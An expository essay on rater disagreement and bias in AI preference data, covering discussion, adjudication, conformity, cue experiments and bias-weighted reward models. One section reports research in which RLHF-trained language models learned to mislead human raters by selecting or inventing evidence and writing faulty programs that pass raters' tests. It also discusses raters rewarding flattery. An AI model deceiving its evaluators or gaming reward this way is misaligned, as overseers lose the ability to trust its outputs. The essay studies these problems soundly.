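If one of these four raters reads the leaflet and switches to B, her switch is evidence that the dose is dangerous. If she would switch 80% of the time when the dose is dangerous and 10% of the time when it is safe, her switch multiplies the odds that it is dangerous by 8. Switches by the other three would add less, because they all read the same leaflet. A rater who switches just to end the argument adds no evidence, since she would do so whether or not the dose was safe.

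Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend that people who disagree exchange their justifications as well as their judgements. The usual way to do this with labels is adjudication, in which raters or experts re-examine a disputed item and give reasons. Its success depends heavily on whether one person's reasons can show the others who is right.

### Problems with a demonstrable answer

Logic puzzles are the most favourable case. In the Wason selection task, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants choose which cards to turn over to test the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". Many people choose E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could.

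In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave a version of this task to college students. Of those working alone, 9% solved it, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. At that rate, a group of six would include someone who could solve it alone only about 43% of the time (1 − 0.91⁶). Some groups therefore probably worked out an answer that none of their members had at the start.

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin described what makes an answer demonstrable in this way:

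1. The group shares a system for settling the question, such as logic or arithmetic.
2. It has enough information to reach the answer.
3. Members who don't know the answer can recognise it when someone proposes it.
4. The member who knows it has the ability, motivation and time to explain it.

In 2014, Emmanuel Trouche, Emmanuel Sander and Hugo Mercier tested whether arguments or confidence persuade people. They showed participants arguments against their answers to reasoning problems, without indicating how confident the arguer was. Many participants who were wrong switched to the right answer, and hardly any who were right switched to a wrong one. In groups, the member with the right answer nearly always persuaded the rest, even when someone else was more confident. Koriat found that confidence tends to follow the popular answer, so it is encouraging that good arguments can persuade people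 without it.

Nesta's *To make better decisions find people to argue with* concludes from such research that most people fail a tricky reasoning problem alone but agree on the right answer once they talk. That is a fair summary for puzzles, but many labelling tasks fail one of Laughlin's conditions. Judging whether a dose is dangerous comes close to meeting them all if the leaflet is clear and up to date. Judging whether a comment is sarcastic may fail the first condition, because raters have no agreed way to settle the question.

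### Knowledge that never comes up

Discussion can also fail because nobody mentions the decisive facts. In the case of the three hypothetical art professionals, what they all knew suggested that the painting was cheap, but the different features each had noticed would together have shown that it was probably expensive. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile.

In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best candidate for student president. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided the information so that another candidate looked better to individual members, fewer than a quarter did. Members tended to discuss what they all knew and what supported their existing preference.

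Part of the reason is arithmetic. If each member of a group of four has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact she knows, a fact that all four know will come up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), but a fact that only one knows will come up just 30%.

Groups are more likely to make the right decision when their members disagree at the start. In 2006 Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a hidden-profile task about four job applicants. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong choice hardly ever found the best applicant. Groups that began in disagreement found the best applicant more often, even if no member had initially chosen that applicant, and more often still if one had. The disagreement seems to have helped by making groups discuss the information more thoroughly.

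A dissenting rater can therefore be useful even when she is wrong. Developers can also ask each rater to write down what she noticed before the discussion starts, so that a fact only one person knows is recorded even if she doesn't get a chance to raise it.

### What a majority of eye specialists missed

Medical images fall between logic puzzles and matters of opinion, because a doctor can point to a spot in a photograph but colleagues may still disagree about what it is. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, studied diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause vision loss. Three retina specialists independently graded 1,813 photographs on a five-step scale (none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative). They then discussed each photograph they had disagreed on, partly online at different times and partly in live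 sessions, until they agreed on a grade.

The agreed grade differed from the original majority grade for 113 photographs, or 6.2%. It was higher for 97 of them and lower for 16. The majority had seen no disease in 80 of the 113, but after discussion the specialists graded 58 of these as mild and 22 as moderate.

The differences matter more among patients who need attention. After discussion, the specialists graded 210 photographs as moderate or worse. Their earlier majority vote had missed 25 (11.9%) of these, while individual specialists had missed between 17.9% and 25.6%, so voting removed some individual oversights and discussion removed more.

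To see what graders miss when they vote, Krause and colleagues also had three general ophthalmologists grade the photographs. The ophthalmologists' majority grade differed from the retina specialists' agreed grade in 193 cases, and a retina specialist reviewed each one. The most common cause, in 69 cases, was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. In 39 cases, the graders disagreed about whether a mark was real or an artefact, such as dust on the lens, and in 33 of these the ophthalmologists had given the higher grade. Another 30 cases were disagreements about whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a small haemorrhage. The retina specialists' own discussions were often about artefacts and the same two kinds of spot.

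### Truth or only agreement?

The agreed grades were themselves the standard, so these figures don't prove that those grades were right. The study did not compare them with a later outcome or a more detailed scan, so "missed" means that the same three people later graded the photograph higher. They could have become more cautious together, which would also explain why most changes were upwards.

Discussion probably helped the graders find some real disease, because the mistakes were of kinds they could check. Once one grader points to a microaneurysm, the others can look at the spot. They can also check for dust on the lens, because it appears in the same place in photographs of different patients.

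A computer model provides some further support. Krause and colleagues measured how well it separated mild or worse disease from no disease, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sharper photographs raised its score from 0.952 to 0.984 against the agreed grades, but by less than 0.01 against the majority's grades. This would make sense if the agreed grades reflected tiny features visible only in sharper photographs. But the researchers had used other agreed grades to adjust the model, and there was no such difference between the two standards for moderate or worse disease.

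Some grades changed because the specialists agreed on definitions. They found that the official scale left it unclear whether a photograph with many haemorrhages was moderate or severe, and they settled many disputes by defining the boundaries more precisely. This makes the grades more consistent, but a different panel could reasonably have put the boundaries elsewhere.

The procedure also left out photographs on which all three raters had agreed from the start. If all three had overlooked the same microaneurysm, nobody would have discussed it. Developers who adjudicate only disputed items can't find unanimous mistakes, so they should also review a random sample of items on which raters agreed.

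### What raters read before they choose

Raters who compare chatbot answers can miss something because they didn't read it. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded what raters read by blurring the text and having them reveal it by moving the mouse. Their dataset, PreferRead, covers 1,000 pairs of answers, and three of the 300 participants judged each pair.

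Raters rarely skipped the beginning of an answer but often skipped words near the end. On average, they skipped about 22 words of the answer they rejected and 16 of the one they chose. They went back to their chosen answer in 38.4% of cases and to the rejected one in 25.4%. Among those who reread anything, 74% looked at their chosen answer last, perhaps to confirm their choice.

In the painkiller case, the dose comes at the end of answer A. Some of the four raters who chose A may have decided halfway through and never seen it. The fifth rater could be better informed just because she read to the end, even without any training in pharmacy. Her reason for dissenting ("look at the last line") would be easy to check.

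Pairs of raters who agreed had read about the same share of the words as pairs who disagreed (58% and 57%), so checking agreement would not reveal how much raters had skipped. Repeatedly switching between the two answers was more common among raters who disagreed, while rereading in general was more common among those who agreed. De Langis and colleagues interpret the first pattern as indecision and the second as careful review, but they had no reference answers to show who chose well. Raters also had to reveal the text with a mouse, which is slower than normal reading and could have made them skip more than usual.

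### Collecting arguments from crowd workers

Most labelling projects can't put three specialists in a room, so researchers have built systems that pass arguments between online workers. In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) asked workers whether a sentence showed that a person had lived in a place. The official rules are tricky. For example, national officials count as having lived in the country they serve, but working in a city doesn't count as living there.

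In MicroTalk, a worker first answers alone. If nobody has yet defended that answer, she writes a justification. If an earlier worker has defended the opposite answer, she reads that argument and can change her mind. In one example, the sentence mentioned "Bush and his secretary of state". A good justification pointed out that someone with a secretary of state must be a national leader, so the rule for officials applies. A poor one said only "He was president", which relies on knowledge from outside the sentence.

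On 20 difficult sentences, the full system reached 84% accuracy. For the same money, majority voting without arguments reached 58%, and a method like Dawid–Skene's reached 64%. Hiring more workers barely helped the simpler methods, because most workers made the same mistakes.

In an early prototype, almost as many workers switched from a right answer to a wrong one because of bad arguments as switched the other way because of good ones. Drapeau and colleagues therefore kept only workers whose justifications scored high on a readability formula based on word and sentence length. In one experiment, these workers' accuracy rose from 63% to 78% when they reconsidered their answers. But the formula measures complexity, so it could exclude a pharmacy worker who wrote "Bleeding risk. Don't take it."

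The choice of sentences may also exaggerate the gain. The correct answer for all 20 was yes, so workers who became more inclined to say yes would have appeared more accurate. A fairer test would include similar sentences for which the correct answer is no.

*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) replaced the single written argument with a live chat. It pairs workers who disagree, lets them reply to each other's points, and can later pair them with other people. On 23 sentences, including the 20 from MicroTalk, average accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 when workers saw only one written argument. Each chat took a worker 225 seconds on average, compared with 14 seconds to reconsider a written argument.

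A second test used word puzzles. In one practice puzzle, workers had to choose from "business", "card" and "knot" a word related to "suit" or "tie" but not to "corporation" or "speed". The answer is "card", because a business is like a corporation and a knot is a unit of speed. With discussion, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%, or from 56 to 83 of the 84 answers that 12 workers gave to seven puzzles. The researchers had designed every puzzle to have one best answer and a clear objection to each alternative, so this result shows how well discussion works when reasons can settle the matter.

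Chen and colleagues also read the chats to see why people changed their answers. For the sentences, they attributed 79% of changes to a persuasive argument and 18% to a better understanding of the rules. These figures may understate conformity, since people who give in out of politeness don't always admit it.

### When discussion leaves raters divided

Some disagreements remain after a fair discussion. For *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (2018), Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues recruited 316 people to judge whether sentences expressed a relation between a person and a place, or whether product reviews were sarcastic. Participants first answered alone. The researchers then formed groups of three with one dissenter each, although some groups lost a member. After two rounds of written discussion, each member privately chose a final label or marked the case "irresolvable".

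Groups were less likely to agree if members blamed the disagreement on a vague definition, contradictory evidence or personal taste. The researchers estimated that the odds of agreement were about a quarter as high when everyone in a group blamed a vague definition as when nobody did. But members gave these explanations after the discussion, so some groups may have blamed the definition because they had failed to agree.

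Disagreements in the sarcasm task were not significantly harder to resolve than those in the more factual one, which suggests that developers shouldn't rely on the type of task to predict what discussion can settle. Groups were also less likely to agree when their members had written similar amounts. That could mean one member with a good explanation often settles a case, or that one talkative member gets the others to give in.

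Schaekermann and colleagues found that discussion can increase accuracy, but their payment scheme makes it harder to tell why people agreed. They offered a bonus to groups whose members all chose the expert answer, and eventually paid it to every group that agreed on a label. A dissenter who didn't expect to persuade the other two members therefore had a financial reason to join them. Developers who want honest final votes should pay for participation or for individual accuracy on items whose answers can be checked.

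### Letting raters withdraw their own labels

Adjudication doesn't have to end in agreement. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) wanted to remove mistakes while keeping legitimate differences in interpretation. Four annotators read 500 pairs of statements and marked whether the first made the second true, made it false or left it open. They could choose more than one label and explained each in a sentence. At least a month later, they read all the explanations, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each made sense for its label.

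In one pair, the first statement was that newspaper inserts might cost "as low as 5 or 6 cents" each, and the second was that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators said the first statement left open whether the second was true, because it gives only a minimum price. Another said it made the second false, because 5 or 6 cents is not $5. After reading the other explanations, she rejected her own, but two of her three colleagues accepted it, so a vote among them would have kept a label she no longer believed.

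The annotators stood by 88.6% of their own explanations, and most of the other annotators accepted 82.8%. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if every annotator who gave it rejects their own explanation for it. This rule removed 129 of the 878 different labels given to the pairs. The average number of labels per pair fell from 1.76 to 1.50, so a good deal of variation remained.

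A withdrawal is good evidence of a slip or misreading, since the names are hidden and the annotator has nothing obvious to gain from it. It is weaker evidence about sincere mistakes, because someone who learned from an outdated handbook would approve her own explanation again a month later.

Colleagues can catch some of these mistakes, but they can also outvote an informed dissenter. Among explanations for "left open" that failed at least one of the two checks, 60% failed only because colleagues rejected them. Either the annotators who wrote these explanations were defending errors or their colleagues had missed something, and the votes don't show which. Agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after annotators withdrew their own labels, and to 0.69 if colleagues' votes decided instead. Like the increase from removing outlying raters, the second increase is not evidence of greater accuracy.

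*EVADE* (2025) adapts the method by having language models write and check the explanations. Checking could then take less human effort, but this can't show whether a particular human rater would withdraw her own label.

### Conformity, status and persuasive mistakes

People sometimes change their answers without changing their minds. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants said aloud which of three lines matched another, after several actors had given the same wrong answer. The participants went along with the actors about a third of the time, although people judging alone almost never made a mistake. Participants conformed much less if one actor gave the right answer or if they could write their answers privately.

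Conformity makes a change of mind less informative. In the leaflet example, a switch by a rater who checked the evidence multiplied the odds by 8. Suppose that 40% of dissenters give in to a majority whatever the evidence, and the rest check it and switch at the same rates as before. A dissenter would then switch 88% of the time if the majority was right (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8) and 46% of the time if it was wrong (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1), so her switch multiplies the odds that the majority is right by only 1.9. If social pressure works only towards the majority, a majority member's switch to the dissenter's side is much stronger evidence.

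Status can sway a group even when the right answer can be demonstrated. In 1954 the psychologist E. Paul Torrance gave bomber crews, each made up of a pilot, a navigator and a gunner, a short arithmetic problem about buying and selling a horse. Crews were more likely to adopt the right answer if the pilot had it than if the gunner did. Anonymity reduces this problem. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates and reasons over several rounds without meeting, and a facilitator passes on a summary. But a facilitator who doesn't understand an unusual reason may leave it out of the summary, so Schaekermann and colleagues kept their participants anonymous and showed them everything.

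A well-written argument can also mislead. Drapeau and colleagues compared the effect of other workers' arguments with that of their own. Workers changed their answers 20% of the time after reading another worker's argument and 46% of the time after reading a researcher's, but the share of changes that led to the right answer was about the same. If both groups started with equal accuracy, the published figures imply that roughly two in three changes were improvements. Final accuracy was 71% with the workers' arguments and 80% with the researchers', a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers' arguments also led more people away from right answers.

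Discussion also tends to increase confidence. Schaekermann and colleagues cite research by Charlan Nemeth in which jurors who had to reach a unanimous verdict argued more, changed their minds more often and were more confident in the verdict. A developer should therefore not treat confidence after a discussion as evidence that the group was right.

### Knowledge that is hard to explain

Some people know things they can't put into words, which philosophers call tacit knowledge. An experienced nurse may see that a patient is getting worse before she can say why, and a native speaker may hear that a sentence is hostile without being able to say what makes it hostile. In a discussion, a rater with this kind of knowledge can lose to someone who argues well for a wrong answer.

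Asking for reasons can even make judgements worse. In 1991 Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students rate strawberry jams and compared their ratings with those of trained tasters. Students who first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with the tasters than did students who only rated the jams. Rating jam is very different from judging whether a dose is safe, but the result is a reason to collect a rater's vote before asking her to explain it. Even a sincere explanation may omit what influenced her, such as an answer's length.

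Tacit knowledge can sometimes be put into words. Irving Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar studied people who sort day-old chicks by sex, a skill that usually takes long practice. In 1987 they reported that brief instructions on what to look for enabled beginners to classify photographs of chicks about as well as experts. Outsiders who study an expert's decisions may therefore be able to find reasons that the expert can't give.

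Developers can judge a rater who can't explain her judgement by her record on similar items with reference answers. A good record justifies taking her dissent seriously, even if she can say only that something looks wrong. If she has no record and gives no reason, her vote is the only evidence developers have.

### Recording votes before the discussion

Developers should record each rater's vote and reason privately before anyone discusses an item. Without this record, they can't tell whether a final vote of five to none for B came about because one dissenter persuaded the other four with a leaflet or because a senior colleague silenced two people who had chosen A. Comparing the first and final votes shows who changed their vote and in which direction, and the reasons help explain why.

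First votes are also the only ones that raters cast without hearing one another. After a discussion, all five votes may rest on one argument, so the developer should treat them as a single conclusion and check the evidence for it. Prelec and colleagues' method needs first votes too, because a forecast of what other raters will say is of little use once everyone has heard their answers.

MicroTalk can lose this information. If the first worker to disagree writes a justification, then changes her answer after reading the opposing argument, the system deletes her justification. Drapeau and colleagues reasoned that she can't have had much confidence in it. But if the pharmacy worker had been swayed by a long and confident defence of answer A, later workers would never have seen her warning about the dose.

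## Testing for a distortion that most raters share

If length had swayed all five raters in the painkiller case, nobody would have chosen B, and the raters would not have disagreed.

The votes may still show an odd pattern. Suppose raters choose the longer answer in 75% of pairs. They may be choosing the better answer every time, with the longer one really being better in 75% of pairs, or they may be choosing whichever answer looks more thorough, which is the longer one equally often. Both explanations produce the same votes, however many raters take part.

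Testing a reward model on votes held back from training doesn't reveal a shared distortion either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that held-back votes from the same raters contain the same distortion. If those raters favour longer answers, a reward model that has learned to reward length will predict their votes well. To detect the distortion, developers have to change the answers, the standard of comparison, the raters or the conditions in which raters work.

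### Changing the cue

The most direct test changes only the suspected cue. A developer could shorten answer A, keep its dose and its advice, and randomly assign raters to compare B with either the long version or the short one. If 80% prefer the long version to B but only 50% prefer the short one, shortening the answer reduced its support by 30 percentage points. The developer would need about 40 raters for each version for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large.

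However, the short version also lacks the explanation of how each drug works, which some users would want. Padding is a cleaner change, because a writer can lengthen an answer by repeating its content. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset whose guidelines told raters to prefer the shorter of two otherwise tied answers. Under that rule, a padded copy should always lose to the original. If most raters choose the padded copy and one rater consistently doesn't, she has shown that length doesn't sway her in the same way, which her vote on the painkiller can't show.

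Developers could test how confident tone affects ratings by using the method in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), which studied how tone affects users' beliefs. The researchers had a language model write two neutral responses to each claim that needed fact-checking, one with little detail and one with a lot. They then made a hedged version of each response, with phrases such as "It is not clear", and an assertive version, with words such as "Undoubtedly", without changing the content or the level of detail. This gave them six responses to each claim.

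Tone can carry information, though, because "It is not clear" is part of a correct answer when the evidence is unclear. The distortion to look for is a preference for confidence that the evidence doesn't justify. Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo found something close to this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. When they varied how assertively models wrote, assertiveness skewed raters' judgements of how many factual errors an answer contained.

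Order is the easiest cue to change, because developers can swap two answers without editing either. Wang and colleagues found that raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. They suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or that the answer raters read last may have made a stronger impression. If half the raters saw each pair in the reverse order, quality would no longer favour either position, so a remaining preference for the second answer would suggest an effect of order.

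A developer can test for flattery by changing the prompt so that, for example, the user in the painkiller case adds that she is fairly sure the combination is safe. Her opinion doesn't make it safer, so if more raters now choose A, they are probably rewarding agreement with the user. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* cites an analysis of existing preference data in which Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views.

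Evidence on length is also mostly observational. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length had the strongest association with participants' ratings of any feature studied, although the survey of their priorities hadn't asked about it. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, compared with 1.93 for lists and headings. Refusals and disclaimers were associated with ratings 2.14 points lower. The researchers controlled for the prompt, the model and the position of the answer. Longer answers also tended to get higher ratings when participants rated two answers from the same model, so the result isn't just due to better models writing more. But longer answers can contain more useful information, and only an experiment could separate the effect of that information from the effect of length itself.

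### Where the cue and the truth point apart

A cue experiment shows what moves the votes, while reference answers can show whether the cue leads raters to the wrong answer. The informative pairs are those in which the cue favours the worse answer, but developers also need pairs in which it favours the better one. In an invented example, three kinds of rater compare a long answer with a short one:

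| Rater | Right when the longer answer is better | Right when the shorter answer is better |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rater | 90% | 30% |
| Rater who always picks the shorter answer | 0% | 100% |
| Informed rater | 90% | 85% |

The last column shows the ordinary rater's weakness, but judged on that column alone, the rater who always picks the shorter answer would look like the best of the three. A dissenter has shown knowledge only if she also recognises when the longer answer is better.

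Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used reference answers to test for a more serious problem, that training on ratings makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained language models to answer questions about long passages or to write programs. For each question, a model chose one of two answers and argued for it. Raters had three minutes to check the answer against the passage, or ten minutes to check a program. The reference answers came from people with no time limit, and a program counted as correct if it passed a full set of tests.

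| Task and source of the reward | Change in raters' approval | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | Up 9.4 points | 46.7% before training, 70.2% after |
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | Up 6.0 points | 41.0% before training, 65.1% after |
| Programs, two simple tests | Up 14.3 points | Up 18.3 points |

The models' correctness barely improved with training. They learned to choose evidence selectively or invent it, and to write faulty programs that passed the tests raters thought of. Adding raters wouldn't have solved this. If five raters had independently accepted wrong answers at the rates in the second row, a majority would have accepted about 34% of those answers before training and 77% after.

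The general chatbot preferences are the closest of the three to ordinary practice. For programs, Wen and colleagues rewarded passing the two simplest tests instead of training on human ratings, because a pilot study had shown that raters relied on simple tests. All the models had only about seven billion parameters, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current systems.

*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports a related gap between preference and safety in answers to clinical cases. Preferred answers were longer on average, and preference was negatively associated with scores for safety-critical qualities. This held for both shorter and longer case descriptions. The result is good evidence that preference can't replace a safety check, but weaker evidence that length caused the gap, since longer answers may differ from shorter ones in many other ways.

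### Raters with a reason to be immune

Developers can also recruit people the suspected distortion is unlikely to affect. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's "Linda problem" shows why this might work. Participants read about Linda, who is outspoken and studied philosophy, and decide whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second option, which can't be more likely. If she has a 5% chance of being a bank teller, and 60% of tellers like her are active feminists, the chance of both is 3%.

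Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, suggest that someone with statistical training would be prepared to spot this mistake. If so, a panel of statisticians would be a good check on a panel of ordinary raters. But in one version of Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment, about 85% of doctoral students in decision science made the same mistake. Developers would be safer recruiting people who have resisted the cue in an experiment than relying on qualifications.

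Researchers should also choose the comparison group according to the distortion they are testing for. For example, if the raters share a vendor, a training course or a schedule, the comparison group should have a different one.

The two groups should then disagree more often on pairs where the cue is present. For example, if the recruited raters disagree with the ordinary ones on 40% of pairs with a padded answer and 10% of pairs without one, length is a plausible explanation. If they disagree on 40% of both kinds of pair, the groups probably differ in knowledge, values or thresholds instead. Reference answers are still needed to show which group is right, because specialists can share a mistake too.

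### More time, tools or facts

Another test is to use the same kind of raters under better conditions. In the painkiller case, a developer could randomly assign raters to read either the leaflet for the blood thinner or a leaflet of similar length about an unrelated drug. If support for A falls from 80% to 30% with the relevant leaflet and stays at 80% with the other, the dissenter's vote probably reflected a fact that most raters lacked.

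The leaflet shouldn't point out which answer is better, or raters may follow the hint. The test should also include pairs of answers where most raters already choose the better one. An informative leaflet should change few of those votes, but raters who think the developer wants them to change their minds may abandon good answers too.

Giving raters more time could reveal a different problem, such as raters never reaching the dose that A gives at the end. In Wen and colleagues' study, people without a time limit wrote the answer key, and people with three minutes often disagreed with it. Haste may have caused some of those errors, but the researchers didn't compare the same kind of raters with and without a limit, so we can't tell how much. A developer could measure the effect by giving half the raters three minutes and the other half fifteen.

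Tools that help raters can introduce a shared distortion of their own. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes a comparison between A and B in which three raters working alone all chose A, as the original user had. Three others had help from a language model, which called B "more complete and nuanced" and described part of A as out of place. All three chose B. The researchers selected this example, so it doesn't show how often assistance has this effect. They also note that the raters couldn't see the earlier conversation, so disagreeing with the user doesn't prove that they reasoned badly. Still, the three assisted votes may have rested largely on one model's comments. When raters who use an assistant move towards a dissenter's view, their shift supports that view only if the assistant is accurate on that kind of item.

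### What raters write about their choices

Asking raters what influenced them would be simpler. The raters in HelpSteer2-Preference wrote a justification for each choice, and Wang and colleagues had a language model identify the factors in these justifications. Raters mentioned a stylistic quality, such as how friendly, entertaining or persuasive an answer was, in only 5.9% of them. They mentioned flattery, meaning that an answer matched the user's writing style or agreed with the user's beliefs, in only 1.4%. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that their guidelines kept raters focused on substance.

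The 5.9% covers only part of what most people would call style. The researchers categorised other stylistic qualities separately because these were close to the dataset's official criteria. By the same method, they found that raters discussed how well written an answer was in 38.0% of justifications, how concise it was in 19.7% and how well structured it was in 13.5%. In the guidelines' example of a slight preference, the justification is that both answers are correct but one has better "style and formatting".

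The figure for flattery is hard to interpret without knowing how often flattery was possible. Many prompts express no belief that an answer could agree with. If only 3% of prompts expressed one, a rate of 1.4% over the whole dataset could mean that nearly half of the relevant justifications mentioned flattery.

Above all, people can't report an influence they haven't noticed. Only 0.3% of the justifications discussed how authoritative an answer sounded, but a confident tone could make an answer seem more accurate, and the rater would then write that she chose it for its accuracy. A rater who was unsure why she preferred an answer could also take an acceptable reason from the guidelines, which ranked instruction following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity.

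We also learn little about dissenters from the analysis. It centred on 6,618 justifications, one for each pair, all written by raters whose choice matched the overall preference. If the dissenter in the painkiller case had written "This dose is dangerous", her justification would have been excluded from that set.

Raters' written justifications would be more informative as part of a cue experiment. If raters switch from a short answer to a padded copy of it and then praise the copy for its accuracy, the padding has influenced them in a way their written reasons don't reveal. Without that comparison, the analysis shows only how raters explain their choices, and that they seldom admit to liking a friendly or flattering answer.

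### Distortions from working conditions

The state raters are in can also distort their judgements. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that people who spend long periods reading about abuse, violence or suicide may start to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional comfort over those that ask a question or suggest practical help. The strain of this reading might come from the preference task itself or from earlier work, such as moderating harmful content for the same vendor.

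The paper uses a simple model to show how large the effect could be. Suppose raters make 20% of their judgements under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. Support for that answer then rises by 3 points overall (0.2 × 15). If the two answers would otherwise have tied, the comforting one gets 53% of the votes. Recruiting more raters under the same conditions wouldn't remove this advantage.

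The audit looks for traces of this preference in finished models:

1. Assemble 200 prompts, with 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and situations on the border between emotional support and a safety refusal.
2. Collect at least five responses to each prompt from every model.
3. Measure features such as how early a response offers comfort and how often it comforts the user compared with suggesting a next step.
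4. Check whether these features are concentrated in responses to distressed users. A general training preference for warmth should raise them for neutral prompts too.

A planned pilot would apply the measures to three versions of one openly available model, taken from successive stages of its training. The paper presents no results yet and says the pilot can't establish a cause. For example, a company may have deliberately trained its model to comfort distressed users, which would produce the same pattern whatever state its raters were in.

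Data about the raters would test this more directly. The paper predicts that raters' preference for unconditional comfort grows as they see more distressing content, but only companies hold the records needed to check this. Researchers could also have raters judge the same pairs under neutral or stressful conditions. The paper recommends ethical review for such studies, since they could harm people who have already experienced trauma. Its hypothesis is plausible but has not yet been tested.

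### Giving suspect votes less weight

Once developers have good evidence of a distortion, they can give less weight to the votes it probably influenced. Horter and colleagues do this by changing a number in the standard formula for training reward models:

P(rater prefers answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r₁ − r₂)))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the reward model's scores for the two answers, and β represents how reliably raters choose the answer with the higher score. Developers normally use the same β for every comparison. Horter and colleagues instead calculate it from D, an estimate by a language model of the probability that bias influenced this particular choice:

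β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

The threshold θ is the probability of bias at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply β falls. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, a choice with a 20% probability of bias gets a β of 0.95, and one with an 80% probability gets 0.05. If the four votes for A in the painkiller case each got 0.05 and the vote for B got 0.95, training would push the reward model towards B.

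The estimate depends on which answer the rater chose, so a dissenter who resists the bias keeps nearly all her weight. A method that discounted every vote on a misleading pair would also discount the votes of people who avoided the mistake.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions designed to provoke well-known errors of reasoning. They simulated the raters instead of using people, marking the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the correct one. On the larger dataset, a model trained with variable weights gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the original model and under 2% for models trained on the same preferences with a fixed weight.

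The gain depended heavily on whether the language model could recognise the bias. For the 21 types of bias that it identified with more than 85% accuracy, the share of correct answers was more than 80 percentage points higher than with fixed weights. For the four types it identified with less than 55% accuracy, the gain was at most one point. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct cases in which the language model consistently picked the wrong answer as the biased one. The method therefore still needs some reference answers, although far fewer than the votes it adjusts.

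Real preference data would be a harder test, because the biased answer was always wrong in the simulation, while in real data a long answer is often the better one. A language model told to look for length bias might give less weight to raters who chose a long answer for good reasons and more to raters who simply dislike reading. It might also favour long answers itself. Horter and colleagues recognise that letting a model reinterpret what people say they prefer risks paternalism, and they defend the practice only where psychologists have shown that people reason badly. That limit seems sensible, and it excludes most questions of taste.

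### Choosing the next check

A developer who reweights existing votes still has to decide whether to collect more evidence about a doubtful label. JABER, Yang and colleagues' method for platforms that review labels, addresses this by jointly tracking whether the current label is right and whether a shared bias is active. With one possible bias, there are four combinations. The table shows an invented case in which the current label is "A is better" and the suspected bias favours long answers.

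| Is the label right? | Is the bias active? | Starting probability | Chance that a reviewer supports the label | Chance that a fresh label agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 35% | 73% | 82% |
| No | Yes | 15% | 73% | 38% |
| Yes | Yes | 15% | 95% | 92% |
| No | No | 35% | 27% | 18% |

JABER then works as follows:

1. It starts with a probability for each combination and, for each kind of check, the chance of every result under each combination.
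2. It considers its options. It can accept the label, ask another reviewer whether the label is right, ask someone for a fresh label, send the item to an arbitrator for a final decision, or leave it unresolved.
3. It works out the expected cost of each option, including the cost of any later checks and the penalty for a wrong or missing label. It chooses the cheapest.
4. If it has asked for a review or a fresh label, it uses Bayes' rule to update all four probabilities. A fresh label that disagrees replaces the current one. It then returns to step 2, until it reaches a decision or runs out of money or permitted steps.

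In each of the first two rows of the table, a reviewer supports the label 73% of the time, so the platform can't tell these two explanations apart by collecting more reviews. If one of them is true, the platform's confidence in the label will settle at 70% (35 to 15).

A fresh label helps decide between the two explanations because its chance of matching the original label is different under each. It agrees with the original 82% of the time if the original is right and there is no bias, but only 38% of the time if the original is wrong and the bias is active. Agreement would raise the chance that the original is right from 70% to 83%. Disagreement would lower it to 41%, and B would become the current label.

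A fresh label can help in practice because the person giving it doesn't see a suggested answer to approve, but it isn't automatically more informative. If length swayed the new rater as strongly, relative to her skill, as it swayed the reviewers, her label would agree 82% of the time under both explanations, so the platform couldn't use it to work out which was true. The platform needs a check that the bias affects differently from the reviewers' judgements.

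Whether arbitration is worth paying for depends on the cost of a wrong label. Suppose the label has a 70% chance of being right, and an arbitrator costs 5 units and is right 90% of the time. If a wrong label costs 20 units, accepting the label has an expected cost of 6 (0.3 × 20) and arbitration has an expected cost of 7 (5 + 0.1 × 20), so the platform should accept it. If a wrong label costs 80 units, the expected costs are 24 for accepting and 13 for arbitration, so the platform should arbitrate. The higher error cost is more realistic for a label about a dangerous dose.

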